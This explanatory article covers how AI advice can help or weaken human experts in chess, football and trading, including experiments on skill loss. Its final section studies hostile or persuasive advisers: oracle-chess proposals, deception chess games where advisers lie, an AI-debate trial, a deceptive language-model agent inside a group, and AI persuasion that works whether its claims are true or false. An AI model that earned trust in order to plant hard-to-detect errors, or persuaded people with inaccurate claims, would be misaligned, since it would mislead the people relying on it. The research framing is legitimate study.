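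The result for the strongest players is informative because the program had predicted a 20-point advantage for them too. The program probably underestimated how well they would follow up Stockfish's moves. That group had only seven players and about 70 games for each kind of advice, so chance could have moved the difference by about 17 points either way. A small advantage may have gone unnoticed, but the simulation suggests it would be tiny in most positions.

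The study also imposed the moves on the players. In practice players can reject a suggestion, and it isn't obvious which kind they would reject more often. A fitted move may look natural and be easy to accept, while a rook sacrifice looks like a blunder until someone explains it. But players who know the program isn't showing them the best move may resent it.

The quality of fitted advice depends on how accurately the model predicts the person's decisions. *Chessformer* presents a newer family of imitation programs, Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves. No model could predict all of the rest, because the same player may choose differently in the same position on another day. A model of an individual coach or trader would be less accurate, because coaches and traders make far fewer recorded decisions than chess players.

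Trainers can use the positions where advice helps most to decide what to teach. Narayanan and colleagues found that, in simulations, the enemy king was exposed 19 percentage points more often in positions where players rated 800 most needed help than in other positions. This difference was much smaller among stronger players. Beginners seem to get good attacks and then fail to finish them, so a week of checkmate exercises might help them more than a better adviser.

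Football's win-probability models have less of this problem than Stockfish. They are built from real games, so the value they give to a successful fourth-down try already reflects the mistakes an average team makes afterwards. A team that is far from average can still get bad advice. If the backup quarterback is playing, a first down is worth less than the model assumes, even if the coach correctly estimates the chance of getting it.

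Anyone who uses fitted advice also has to change how decisions are scored. If a trainer scores them by Stockfish's evaluation, a player who accepts the queen exchange in the invented position will be marked as following wrong advice and will appear over-reliant, even though the exchange gives him the best chance of winning.

### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Stockfish's best move suits someone who will follow all of its later advice, and the fitted move suits someone who will get none. Most experts fall between these extremes. For example, some of the tournament players tested by Bouacida and colleagues stuck to their first evaluation even when the advice was good.

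In *The best decisions are not the best advice*, Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet look for recommendations that still work well when people don't follow all of them, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Ignoring a recommendation can be especially harmful when it is the second half of a plan.

Suppose a model gives a trader a two-part plan, to buy a volatile share today and to sell it when a second signal arrives. The plan earns $1,000 if he follows both parts, but loses $1,000 if he buys and then ignores the signal to sell. The alternative is a smaller trade with an automatic order to sell, which earns $400 if he makes it. If he does nothing, he earns nothing. (All these figures are invented.) If *f* is the share of recommendations he follows, the expected profits are

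two-part plan: *f* × [*f* × $1,000 − (1 − *f*) × $1,000]

automatic trade: *f* × $400.

The two-part plan is better only if *f* is above 70%. If *f* is below 50%, the plan loses money, so the trader would be better off without advice.

| Share of recommendations followed | Two-part plan | Automatic trade |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $720 | $360 |
| 60% | $120 | $240 |
| 40% | −$80 | $160 |

The example assumes that the trader is equally likely to follow each instruction. Many traders will buy readily but refuse to sell at a loss, so a firm should measure the two separately. If a trader follows 95% of signals to buy and 40% of signals to sell, he will usually carry out the first half of the two-part plan but not the second. The firm couldn't tell this from his overall rate of 67.5%.

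The firm should tell him why he is getting the smaller trade. Otherwise he can't judge whether to override it, and he may see its modest returns as evidence that the model is poor. Telling him also gives him a reason to follow more recommendations, because he can see what his refusals cost. If he follows 60% of recommendations, his best option is the automatic trade, worth $240 on average. If he followed 90%, his best option would be the two-part plan, worth $720, which is $480 more.

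### Narrowing the options

An adviser can also rule out bad options and let the expert choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a firefighting game. Each round showed a forest of 100 tiles, some burning. At every turn the player chose one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring tiles.

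An AI scored every burning tile, with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Players could choose only tiles that scored within a set distance of the best one, so a distance of 0 left essentially one option and a distance of 1 allowed every tile. The researchers tried many distances, and about 0.1 worked best. With that limit, people did 29.65% better than people playing alone, on a measure close to the number of tiles lost. The AI alone was also far better than unaided people, but people choosing from the limited set did 2.31% better than the AI.

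Combinations of people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two working alone, so even a 2% improvement is notable. The players didn't have to decide when to trust the AI, which people often get wrong. The AI removed the bad options, and the players chose among the rest, which it rated almost equally.

Salant and Spenkuch found that complexity makes chess players more likely to choose inferior moves, presumably because it hides the moves' flaws. This is another reason to remove bad options, since a list that leaves out complicated mistakes would protect players from errors they are unlikely to spot themselves.

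The firefighting game had no human opponent, and its AI was much less dominant than Stockfish is in chess. A player who chooses among Stockfish's top three moves will usually do worse than one who plays the first. Narrowing the options is more promising in football, where a model can often rule out a punt but can't reliably rank a kick against going for it. If going for it gives a 62% chance of winning, a kick 61% and a punt 48%, an analyst who lists everything within two percentage points of the best option will offer the first two. If the kick falls to 55%, the list has only one entry and becomes an action signal.

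In chess, an analyst should set the distance in centipawns or win probability rather than as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst moves. That gap is usually large, because almost every position has a legal move that gives away the queen. If the best move is worth +0.5 pawns and the worst −9.5, a tenth of the gap is a whole pawn, so a list of moves within that distance of the best would include serious mistakes.

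Another way to narrow the options is hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other chooses a move with it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes a version in which a person and an AI share the two roles, and the person can swap roles between turns. When the AI names the piece, the player still has to work out why, and can still move it to the wrong square.

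The players in the firefighting game couldn't choose a tile that the AI had excluded, but a trader who knows about a merger needs a way to choose an option that isn't on the list, subject to the firm's override rule. If the best-rated option is always at the top, a hurried expert will probably take it without looking at the others, so the adviser should vary the order when the expert is meant to make the choice.

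### Explanations and confidence figures

Any of these forms can include an explanation or a confidence estimate. These help if they let the expert tell good advice from bad, but they may instead lead the expert to accept more of both. An improved score is not enough to tell which has happened.

The invented expert with 100 decisions accepted 14 of 28 useful recommendations and two of eight harmful ones, and scored 72. If explanations led him to accept 21 of the useful ones and four of the harmful ones, his score would rise to 52 + 21 + 4 = 77, where the final 4 counts the harmful ones he still rejected. But his acceptance rate would rise by 25 percentage points for both kinds of advice. He would be more obedient, and would gain only because this adviser is usually right when they disagree. If the adviser's useful and harmful recommendations were equally common, the same change would gain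 him nothing.

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, cites one experiment in which explanations reduced over-reliance and another in which explanations based on the AI's inputs reduced it only for easy decisions. Short, checkable reasons seem to have helped people with the alien-medicine puzzles, but explanations did not help with the law-school questions.

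These results make sense if an explanation helps only when checking it is easier than solving the problem. A chess engine can justify a move by showing that the obvious reply allows checkmate in two, which most club players can confirm in seconds, but they can't confirm a line of 12 moves. A comment that the move "improves the position of the pieces" would sound just as plausible if the move were a mistake. For a fourth-down decision, the most useful explanation may be the threshold and the estimated chance of success, since the coach can compare the estimate with what he knows about his injured blocker.

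A confidence figure helps the expert see which recommendations to check. Suppose the adviser in the invented example is confident in its recommendation in 28 of the 36 disagreements, and 24 of those recommendations are useful. The other eight are uncertain, and half of them are useful. If the expert follows all the confident recommendations and judges the uncertain ones as well as he did before, he accepts two of the four useful ones and rejects three of the four harmful ones. His score is 52 + 24 + 2 + 3 = 81, one more than if he followed every recommendation.

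If he instead rejected every uncertain recommendation, he would score 80, the same as if he followed every recommendation. The marks help him beat that score only because he can still tell some good advice from bad, and they let him concentrate on eight decisions instead of 36. They help only if the adviser is wrong much more often when it is uncertain, which a firm can check from its records before showing anyone the marks.

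An expert can easily mistake a win probability for the model's confidence in its advice. Suppose a football team has a 69% chance of winning if it goes for it, and the analyst tells the coach "go, 69%". The coach may think the model is only 69% sure that going for it is better, when it may be almost certain. When a team is far ahead and both options give about a 95% chance of winning, he may think the model is 95% sure of its advice, when its estimates for the two options barely differ. The analyst should therefore report the difference in win probability between the options, with its margin of error.

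A trainer can test an explanation or a confidence figure by showing it on a random half of practice decisions and comparing how often people accept useful advice and how often they accept harmful advice, with and without it. The addition helps judgment if it widens the gap between those two rates. The practice set should include plenty of wrong advice, and the trainer should use the real time limit, because an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read may be useless to a coach who has 40 seconds to decide.

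### Matching the form to the expert

| Form | Best use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Best move (action signal) | Little time, a reliable adviser, and help that continues until the plan is complete | The expert stops thinking and plays worse when the help ends |
| Warning (attention signal) | Strong experts who have time to think | Weaker experts can't find the answer, and silence makes people careless |
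| Narrowed options | An adviser that is better at ruling out bad options than at ranking good ones | The list omits the right option, or the expert just takes the first entry |
| Move fitted to the player | Occasional help for weak and average players who then continue alone | The adviser underestimates the player and recommends something too simple |
| Advice for partial followers | Plans with several steps, for experts who often abandon them halfway | The expert's habits change and the adviser doesn't notice |
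| Added explanation | Reasons that the expert can check faster than he could solve the problem | A plausible reason makes wrong advice more convincing |
| Added confidence figure | An adviser that is wrong much more often when it is uncertain | The expert confuses it with the chance of winning |

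## How to keep the expert's own skill

A football coach who can no longer estimate the chance of gaining two yards can't tell when a model's estimate is wrong. Judging advice takes much of the same skill as making the decision unaided, so an employer who wants useful overrides in five years has to make sure the expert keeps practising.

An expert can use a machine to study between contests or to get help while making a decision, and the two uses affect skill differently. Chess players can study with an engine but must compete without one, so every serious game gives them unaided practice. A trader whose screen shows a signal for every order gets no such practice unless someone arranges it.

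### Studying with a machine between contests

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but hardly anyone in the Soviet Union could get one until about 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (*Training with AI*, 2023) used this difference to estimate how much practice against a machine helps. They compared players in the two regions from 1970 to 2000, using data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

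Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by a small amount, about 11 points on average. That raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. Western players pulled ahead only after 1977, and the gap closed after 1989. The benefit went to players weaker than the best computer on sale, and it was larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find.

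The researchers knew where players lived but not who owned a computer, so their average includes people who never used one. The gain for actual users was probably larger. But Soviet players probably also found it easier to travel and buy Western chess books after 1989, which could explain some of their catching up.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go. From 2017, professional players could learn from a free program stronger than any of them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 by how much each lowered the player's chance of winning compared with a program's choice.

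Move quality had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply. The researchers also looked at novel moves, meaning the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before the new programs, novel moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which almost closed the gap. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

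In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar change in 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before the free program appeared, a professional's average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of win probability compared with the program's choice. Afterward, this loss fell by about 30%. Professionals can't use programs during matches, so the change reflects what they could do alone. Young players improved more.

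Comparing play before and after 2016 can't rule out the effects of other changes in professional Go at the time. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes the best check, a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not significantly improve, while players with access did. Military service may have limited other kinds of practice too, but the result makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

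Elite chess shows no such jump, even after newer engines arrived in the late 2010s. One likely reason is that chess engines had already surpassed every human by the mid-2000s, so players could learn only slightly more from the newer ones. The best juniors did improve suddenly around 1999, but they were getting strong engines and the internet at about the same time.

Access to a strong chess engine doesn't guarantee that players learn from it. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people on Lichess, where players can have Stockfish analyse any finished game for free. People were about twice as likely to request an analysis after a win as after a loss (21% against 11%). Analysing losses was associated with later improvement, and analysing wins with slightly worse play.

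Both effects disappeared when Riedl and Bogert corrected for motivation. Motivated players are more willing to study their defeats, and they might have improved just as much with puzzles or books. The correction relies on indirect signs of motivation, such as whether someone had already discovered the analysis feature, so the true effects may not be exactly zero. The study also covered only each person's first 50 games against computer opponents, while the Go professionals had years to study and played for a living.

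### Asking for the answer during a game

In the 12-week chess trial, students who had a button that revealed the best move improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students without it. The groups differed only in the button. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both groups got a warning at critical positions, chose a move, and then saw an explanation of the best move if they had missed it. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the participants were 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, who could earn bonuses of up to $150.

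INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students who had a button for AI help used it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They did better in training games with it but worse in tests without it. Most of the harm came from asking about positions they could have solved with some effort. Asking about very easy or hopelessly difficult ones made little difference.

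Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made success less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing 24% fewer would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. More than half of the shortfall would then have come from what students did during the games.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap remained weeks after the training ended. The students had expected this problem, and one said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Glessmer reports that when researchers asked the button group what kind of training they would choose in future, the most popular answer, at 40%, was training with no tips.

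Even the students with the button improved more than club players outside the trial, though those who signed up may have been more motivated to begin with. A little AI help may not harm skill. In a logical-reasoning task, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that light users of on-demand AI did about as well as people who used none, while heavy users ended up weaker than comparable people. Participants chose how much help to ask for, so some heavy users may have learned less because they were less interested in the task.

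### What the expert stops practising

To choose a chess move, a player has to think of possible moves, predict the replies and judge the resulting positions. A player who asks an AI for the move skips this work.

Predicting first also makes feedback more useful. A player who expected his opponent to retreat, and then sees the engine capture his rook, learns which reply he overlooked. If he had seen the engine's line first, it would probably have looked obvious, and he wouldn't have learned that he couldn't find it alone.

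The judgments an expert hands over to a machine are often the ones he needs to check it. Suppose a coach reads the chance of success from a chart on every fourth down for three seasons. When a substitute quarterback comes on, the coach knows that the chart's figure is too high, but he can no longer judge whether to lower it by three percentage points or 15. Estimating the chance himself on ordinary fourth downs would have given him the practice he needs to make that adjustment.

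An expert who has lost skill plays worse even when he tries his hardest. Poulidis and colleagues observed weaker play just after an action signal, but that may only mean that players had briefly stopped concentrating.

### Why memorised moves stop helping

Some chess players study by memorising an engine's best line. If a player learns a line 12 moves deep and his opponent has an 80% chance of choosing each expected reply, the chance that the game is still following the line is about 33% after five replies and about 7% after all 12.

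A memorised move can be a mistake if the opponent hasn't played as expected. For example, a bishop sacrifice may win because a black knight blocks the king's escape. If Black has already moved the knight, the same sacrifice loses a bishop for nothing. Gaessler and Piezunka point out that small departures from a known case can call for entirely different moves, so they think people need to practise against an opponent who responds.

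An opponent's unexpected reply is often weaker than the one in the engine's line, but a player can exploit it only if he understands the purpose of the expected reply. Practice against machines may not teach this well. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Computers don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who train with them see fewer human mistakes.

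The Go professionals seem to have learned more than sequences of moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the moves that matched the program's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed the improvement. Replies made just after an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players may still have memorised smaller patterns that occur in many games.

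Studying with the same engine can also make rivals more alike. Riedl and Bogert found that the variety of openings on Lichess fell after updates to its analysis feature but rose after other updates. That fall is compatible with the greater novelty in Go, because a move that nobody had played before 2016 can become everyone's favourite a year later. A competitor who learns only the moves the engine ranks highest will be easier to prepare for.

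### A training routine

Experts should record their own decision before they see the AI's advice, as they do when a trainer measures deference. They should also record a prediction, such as the reply a chess player expects or a coach's estimate of the chance of success. The best evidence for deciding first comes from the chess trial, where the students who improved most had to choose a move before they could see the answer. For training programs that must have a help button, Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second delay or a limit on requests per session, but the trial tested neither.

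The expert then compares his answer with the machine's, starting with the decisions where they differ most. The evidence that this comparison builds skill by itself is weak, since Riedl and Bogert found no benefit from engine analysis after accounting for motivation. People tend to review their successes when left to themselves, so a trainer should choose the cases. A trader should review the trades where his forecast was furthest from the model's, including those that made money.

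Next, he explains the difference in his own words before reading the machine's explanation. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites an analysis of 64 studies in which asking learners to explain things to themselves moderately improved learning. Their own explanations sometimes worked better than explanations they were given. The studies covered teaching in general, so the benefit for a grandmaster or head coach may differ.

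An expert's explanation of why an engine recommends a move can be wrong, but a chess player can test his by changing the position. If he thinks a sacrifice works because of where a knight stands, he can move the knight and see whether the engine still recommends the sacrifice. A coach can do the same by changing the distance or the score in the model.

The expert also needs regular practice without AI help, preferably against people, because they make the mistakes he has to learn to exploit. The findings on blunders and on heavy AI users support this indirectly, but they don't show how often he should practise this way. Traders can use a simulated account with the signals switched off, so they don't give up real profits.

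The last step is to practise with planted errors, which are wrong recommendations that a trainer mixes in with good ones. If an adviser is wrong 5% of the time, a session of 40 recommendations will contain about two errors, too few to learn much from. The trainer could raise that to eight. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a machine might train people better if it sometimes made mistakes, but they were writing about practice opponents, not advisers, and did not test the idea.

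Planted errors should resemble the adviser's real ones, such as an outdated roster or a missing injury. The trainer should tell the expert beforehand that the session contains errors, reveal them the same day, and never plant them in a real contest. An expert who gets used to eight errors in 40 may become too suspicious, so the trainer should also tell him the adviser's real error rate, run some sessions at that rate, and count the good advice he rejects.

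### How lost skill shows in the records

An expert's results can improve while his own skill declines. Suppose two seasons of constant help change the record of the hypothetical expert, who makes 100 decisions and whose adviser is right 80 times, as follows.

| | First season | Third season |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 60 | 50 |
| Useful advice accepted | 14 of 28 | 34 of 38 |
| Harmful advice accepted | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
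| Final answers right | 72 | 78 |

The expert now follows almost all of the advice and catches only two of the eight harmful recommendations instead of six, though an employer who looked only at the last row would think he had improved. If a faulty data feed made the advice much worse for a day, he would probably catch less of the bad advice than he would have two seasons earlier. If the system went down, he would get ten more decisions wrong in every hundred.

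A similar pattern appears among students. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their scores on closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18–24%, though the full drop took about two years to appear. These estimates depend on the assumption that, without AI, the students would have developed like those who weren't yet using it. If the delay is similar for traders, a three-month trial of a new system could miss most of the loss of skill.

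Experts may not notice that they are losing skill. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment in which pupils with unrestricted AI thought they had learned as much as their classmates, then did worse in an exam without AI. Changes in behaviour can reveal the loss earlier. In the chess trial, students asked for more help and practised less while their assisted results still looked good. A trainer can also watch for experts who spend less time on their first answers and can no longer give reasons for them.

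A fall from 60 to 50 right answers in 100 could easily be due to chance. An analyst would need nearly 400 decisions from each period to detect a change of that size reliably. A chess trainer can collect that many in a few weeks with puzzles, but the two sets must be equally difficult for the comparison to be fair. A football coach faces too few real fourth downs, so his analyst would have to test him on situations from past games that the coach doesn't remember.

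An expert's first answers can also get worse because he knows that advice is coming and doesn't try. To tell carelessness from lost skill, a trainer can occasionally test him without the machine and offer a small prize for doing well. The test should come with little warning so that it measures what he has retained, like the surprise test in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, which students took 45 days after studying. If he gets about 60% right, he still has the skill and needs a reason to use it, such as a bonus that depends partly on his first answers. If he gets only 50%, he needs more practice without help, and his employer should let him overrule the machine in fewer cases until he recovers.

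## How to test judgment against an adviser that persuades or misleads

The advisers described so far make unintentional mistakes. A football model may overrate a kick, but it doesn't select errors the coach will miss. An adviser built to make the expert lose can choose the errors he is least likely to notice, then argue for them. So an expert may catch far fewer of its mistakes, even if he catches most of those made by an adviser that isn't trying to mislead him.

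Few experts will ever use a program that works for the other side. But a broker that earns more when clients trade more could supply their trading software, and an intruder could tamper with a team's model. Even an honest adviser that argues well can persuade an expert to follow mistaken advice.

### Chess advice from a program built to mislead

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment to test people's judgment against an adviser that may persuade or mislead them, but reports no results. An *oracle* is an AI that can only exchange messages with people, a restriction that some researchers suggest for very powerful systems. Chess programs already play far better than people, so chess would let people practise with such an adviser at little risk.

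Each player gets one adviser, called an oracle, for a whole game. A friendly oracle tries to make the player win, and a hostile one tries to make the player lose. Players know the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind they have. The player picks a move before seeing any advice, and can then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposes, so researchers can see when the advice changed a decision. Training the oracles takes millions of games, so other programs would act as the players at first, and people would replace them later.

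A player who can't evaluate the advice at all can still work out whether to follow it. If *q* is the chance that the oracle is friendly, following it is right when

*q* × W_friendly + (1 − *q*) × W_hostile > W_alone,

where the three W's are the player's chances of winning after obeying a friendly oracle, after obeying a hostile one, and without advice. Suppose these are 95%, 5% and 50%. The player should obey if *q* is above 50%. In a nearly lost position they might be 50%, 0% and 10%, and then obeying pays if *q* is above 20%. (These figures are invented.) As Miller and colleagues point out, a desperate player may follow an adviser that is probably hostile. A test of judgment should therefore use balanced positions, where following blindly doesn't pay.

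Good advice is only weak evidence that an adviser is friendly. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player opens two of many doors and the adviser suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small one, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first. A hostile adviser would never do so, because nothing it did afterwards could offset the player's gain. A player who finds the great prize by following the first suggestion can therefore trust the second.

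The game can also include a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, with a penalty far larger than the great prize. A hostile adviser would then give away the prize to lead the player into the trap, so the first suggestion no longer shows whether the adviser is friendly.

The same reasoning applies to a trader trying out an unfamiliar adviser. Ten good tips worth $1,000 each are poor evidence of honesty if the eleventh could lose him $50,000. The trader can limit the danger by keeping each order small compared with what the adviser has already earned him.

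A friendly oracle, by contrast, may have to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player will believe in, because the best move can look absurd to a person. *Three-Body Alignment* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a chess system that used a language model. When the researchers made its explanations more like a grandmaster's, an engine rated its moves worse.

### The first game of deception chess

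In 2023 Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, organised a simpler version with people as advisers. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested it to find out whether people could benefit from expert advice when most of the experts were lying. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Alex, the weakest of the four participants, played White against the chess program Komodo 12. The three stronger players gave advice in a group chat. Zane was honest, while the other two, aphyer and Adam, secretly wanted Alex to lose.

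Alex's rating was roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers' ratings were up to about 1,600. Zane estimated the program's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. By those estimates, Alex would have scored about one point in ten games against it without help. The game had a three-hour limit and took about two and a half hours.

The hostile advisers knew the opening better than Zane did, and they began by suggesting good moves so they wouldn't give themselves away. Adam later thought he had aroused suspicion on move 7 by recommending a bishop move that the group rejected as too risky. An engine rated the bishop move about as good as the move Alex played.

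White's first big mistake came on move 17, when Adam suggested pushing a pawn. Nobody objected much, because Zane, an honest adviser, had overlooked Black's best reply. Four moves later, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, a hostile adviser, warned that the queen could get trapped and said the suggestion was probably a plot to help Black. Alex believed aphyer and played a quieter queen move, which was the best one available, so aphyer gained trust by correcting Zane's mistake.

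Adam then recommended a pointless king move and stuck with it even though everyone else called it terrible. He thought an honest adviser wouldn't back down just because two liars and a weaker player disagreed.

On move 30, Zane suggested giving up a far-advanced pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. The sacrifice looked suspicious, so Alex chose a different move. By then the program had made several bad mistakes, and Alex won easily anyway.

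At the end of the game, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer was the honest adviser, so Alex had won without working out whom to trust. Judging the moves was enough to win this game, partly because aphyer had given so much good advice. But an adviser who has earned that much trust can use it to pass off a single disastrous recommendation, and Alex would probably have followed one from aphyer.

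Zane later wondered whether he should have avoided suggesting moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right. A reader proposed a more honest solution, in which the adviser names the best move, admits that it looks suspicious, and offers a safer second choice. That would have suited move 30, where Alex had more than one way to win.

### A second game, and what two games can show

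The second player, Max, was new to chess and had advisers rated about 1,900 on the site Chess.com. His opponent was a weaker version of the same program. Again, one adviser, Conor, was honest and the other two were not. Max had trouble with chess notation and once played a different move from the one his advisers suggested. He also thought only one adviser was lying.

On move 22, Blake, one of the hostile advisers, urged Max to take a rook. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder because White could then capture Max's queen. Time was running short, and Max took the rook at once. White took the queen and checkmated Max 12 moves later.

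Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. If he was already sure on move 22, identifying the liar didn't protect him, because he had no time to work out what to do about it. Zane thought the lack of time was the main cause of the defeat.

The wider skill gap also helped the liars. Max couldn't follow a line of play beyond a move or two, so his advisers had to argue from general principles, such as the value of attacking. Conor struggled to show why his principle mattered more in that position than his rivals' did.

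Two games can't show how often people resist bad advice. Max might have lost even with three honest advisers, but nobody tested that. The opponents were weak programs that did little to set traps, and the first one gave away material when Alex was already doing well. Human advisers also make honest mistakes that a far stronger machine wouldn't, while their lies are probably easier to catch. Over a whole game, the player can also learn from how earlier suggestions turned out, as a trader can with small orders but not with a single large one.

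A version with language models avoids some of these problems but leaves out people. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discuss and vote on each chess move. The group played 20 games in each condition against an engine set to a rating of 2,200.

| Team | Median final advantage, in centipawns |
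|---|---|
| Four honest members | +198 |
| One weak but honest member | +91 |
| One deceiver | −285 |
| Four honest members, warned of a possible deceiver | +47 |
| One deceiver, with the others warned | +145 |

The deceiver did far more damage than the weak member. The warning helped a lot when there was a deceiver, but it set the honest team back by about one and a half pawns because members began to suspect each other. People may react differently, but anyone who warns a coach about bad advice should check whether the coach also starts to reject good advice.

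### Is judging a move easier than finding it?

The case for keeping a weaker person in charge of a stronger adviser often depends on the idea that judging an answer is easier than finding one. There is good reason to believe this in chess, where a player looking for the best move may have to compare 30 legal moves, while a player judging a recommendation has to examine only one. If he sees that his opponent could reply by winning his queen, he can reject the recommendation without knowing what to play instead.

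Approving a good move is harder because the player has to check that none of the opponent's replies refutes it. A player who rejects every move he can't verify will avoid some traps but also reject brilliant sacrifices, as Alex did on move 30.

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried out the judge's role on a few LessWrong readers. He showed them two chess positions and played the part of two AI advisers in each, at least one of them deceptive. Readers saw a finished debate about the first position and could question the advisers about the second.

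One reader, who estimated his rating at about 1,450, initially sided with the honest adviser in the first debate. He tried to follow that adviser's long analysis, couldn't verify it, and noticed that it left out a strong move. He became suspicious and switched to the other adviser's weaker move. A much stronger player, rated 2,100, chose the same weaker move. Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in quality for a good test, so these errors did little harm.

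In the second position, the honest adviser's move gave White an advantage of about two pawns, and the deceiver's left White about two pawns behind. The player rated 1,450 questioned both at length, put 75% on the deceiver, and chose the blunder. To test them, he had pretended to be considering two moves of his own, either of which would have kept the game level and so been better than the move he chose.

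He had asked detailed questions about replies that turned out not to matter, but none about the pawn capture that refuted the move. Even with an engine's help afterwards, he couldn't see why Black was winning after six more moves by each side. Willis thought asking the honest adviser about the deceiver's main claim would have revealed the disagreement. An expert with two advisers and enough time can do this routinely by putting each adviser's strongest argument to the other.

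Another reader, rated about 1,400, leaned towards the honest adviser in both positions because the deceivers had ignored obvious replies. Checking for ignored replies is sensible but not reliable, since the player rated 2,100 noticed the same kind of omission in the first position and still chose the weaker move.

Judging gets harder when the refutation is further away. Suppose a player notices each necessary reply 90% of the time, and misses the refutation if he misses any of them. (These figures are invented.)

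| Replies the player must see | Chance of finding the refutation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 12 | 28% |

If an honest adviser's mistakes are spread evenly over the three depths, the player catches 54% of them. A hostile adviser that can see 12 replies ahead will offer only the deepest mistakes, and the player will catch 28% of those. A stronger hostile adviser could set even deeper traps. A stronger honest adviser finds better moves, but its best ones are harder to verify, so the player may lose part of the benefit.

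Miller and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms. If checking is easy, a hostile adviser can do little except waste the player's time, though under time pressure that may be enough. If the player can check only some answers, a friendly adviser will probably look for the best answer the player can check. The hardest case is advice that the player can check only roughly. A recommendation that seems slightly good may then be much better or much worse than it looks, depending on whether the adviser is friendly or hostile.

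A trainer can measure how much easier it is for a player to judge moves than to find them. In a random half of the positions, the player has to find the best move alone, and in the other half he chooses between the best move and a bad one. Suppose he finds 40% of the best moves and chooses correctly in 75% of the pairs. He would score 75% on the pairs if he knew the answer to half of them and guessed the rest, because guessing is right half the time. His judging score, corrected for guessing, is therefore 50%, only a little better than his 40% for finding.

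The trainer then repeats the test with longer refutations. If the player's score on the pairs falls to 55%, the player knows the answer in only about one pair in ten and is guessing on the rest. For refutations of that length, the player needs other protection, such as a second adviser or a limit on how much one decision can lose.

### How persuasive machines are

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from politics and fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, talked to an AI or a person for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated it again.

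The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by about eight points on average, but the AI shifted them more. Forty-three debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it.

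| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | Not applicable |

When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The researchers think its advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version, and persuaders who made more claims tended to change more minds.

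Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could also barely tell when a partner was making things up. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with the impression that the partner had lied.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect on opinions had also mostly faded after five to ten months, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9.

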